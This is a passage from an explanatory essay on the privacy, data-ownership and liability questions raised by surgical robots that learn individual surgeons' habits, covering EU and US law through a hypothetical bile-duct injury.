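A hospital can't easily rely on employees' consent to being recorded. European data protection authorities consider such consent rarely valid, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The hospital would usually need another legal basis, and would have to tell staff what it records and why. If a scrub nurse objects, the problem is harder, because the robot can't learn handovers from recordings of the surgeon alone. Storing only the positions of hands and instruments would intrude less, though it might still identify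 people.

EU law doesn't make anyone the outright owner of this data. Since September 2025, the Data Act has given the user of a connected device, normally the hospital here, a right to access the data it generates, but not what the manufacturer infers from that data. Surgeons can ask for a copy of their personal data, but their right to take it elsewhere in a reusable form is narrower and, according to data protection authorities, also excludes inferences. A surgeon who changes hospitals might therefore get the recordings but not the profile. Hospitals and manufacturers should settle this by contract before the first recording.

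Hospital managers may also want to see the data. Maestro can send its event logs and telemetry to the cloud, and Moon Surgical (2025) advertises a platform that gives surgical teams and administrators access to insights from procedures. This could help a hospital plan its operating lists, but a surgeon's profile could also show how long the surgeon hesitates or how often they ask for another clip. If a hospital used AI to evaluate staff from such data, the AI Act would class that use as high-risk from December 2027, even if the high-risk rules did not cover the robot itself. The hospital would also have to inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand.

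American staff have less protection. The main federal health privacy law protects patients, not the people who treat them. Illinois has a strict law on fingerprints and other biometric data, but in 2023 the state's supreme court held that it did not cover fingerprints hospitals collected from nurses when they opened locked medicine cabinets to treat patients. A hospital could make a similar argument about a robot's recordings of clinicians' hands and voices.

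Even if the law allows managers to see the profiles, there is a practical reason to keep them from doing so. Surgeons who expect a manager to review the recordings may operate differently while the robot is learning, so it would learn habits they don't normally have.

### Who is liable for a habit the surgeon taught?

Suppose a consultant usually closes the cystic duct with one clip fewer than colleagues, and the robot has learned to offer scissors early. A trainee operates while the consultant's profile is running, takes the scissors as a cue, and cuts. The only clip on the patient's side slips, and bile leaks into the abdomen.

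The patient's most familiar claim would be for negligence by the trainee or the supervising surgeon. A court would ask whether a competent surgeon would have cut at that point, and the robot's offer would be a weak defence. Kernbach and colleagues warn that fully autonomous robots would create gaps in liability, because today's rules rely on identifiable people remaining accountable. The gap is small here because a person made the cut. The hospital could also be liable, both as the employer and for failing to check whose profile the robot was using.

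It is much less clear whether the consultant is liable for teaching the robot. Operating in one's usual way doesn't seem careless towards somebody else's future patient. The claim would be stronger if the consultant had approved an update that listed "offers scissors after two clips" and had then let a trainee use the updated robot. Surgeons therefore have an incentive not to review the profile, because a review leaves evidence that they knew about the habit. Hospitals could remove this incentive by making review compulsory.

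Surgeons also have a legal reason not to teach a robot unusual habits. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that doctors are generally protected when they follow the accepted standard of care, so the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. A robot profile that departs from standard practice does not give surgeons this protection.

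In the EU, a manufacturer has a weak defence if it argues that the surgeon taught the robot the behaviour that caused harm. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Under its recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer owes the patient the same amount even if someone else contributed to the harm, though it may try to recover some of the money from the hospital. Its defence would be stronger if the hospital had disabled the robot's fixed limits.

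American product liability law varies by state. The US Supreme Court has blocked many state claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review, but far fewer over devices that the FDA cleared as equivalent to an existing one, as it did with Maestro. In a 2017 case about the da Vinci robot, Washington's supreme court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital that bought the robot as well as the surgeon. The maker of an adaptive robot would be wise to warn hospitals that profiles can pick up unsafe habits.

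To bring any of these claims, the patient would need to know which profile was running and what the robot offered. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That is far too short, because under the new directive patients can bring claims up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Hospitals should keep retired profiles and their logs for as long as a claim is possible. A surgeon who leaves may ask for their profile and logs to be deleted, but the GDPR allows the hospital to keep data it needs for legal claims.
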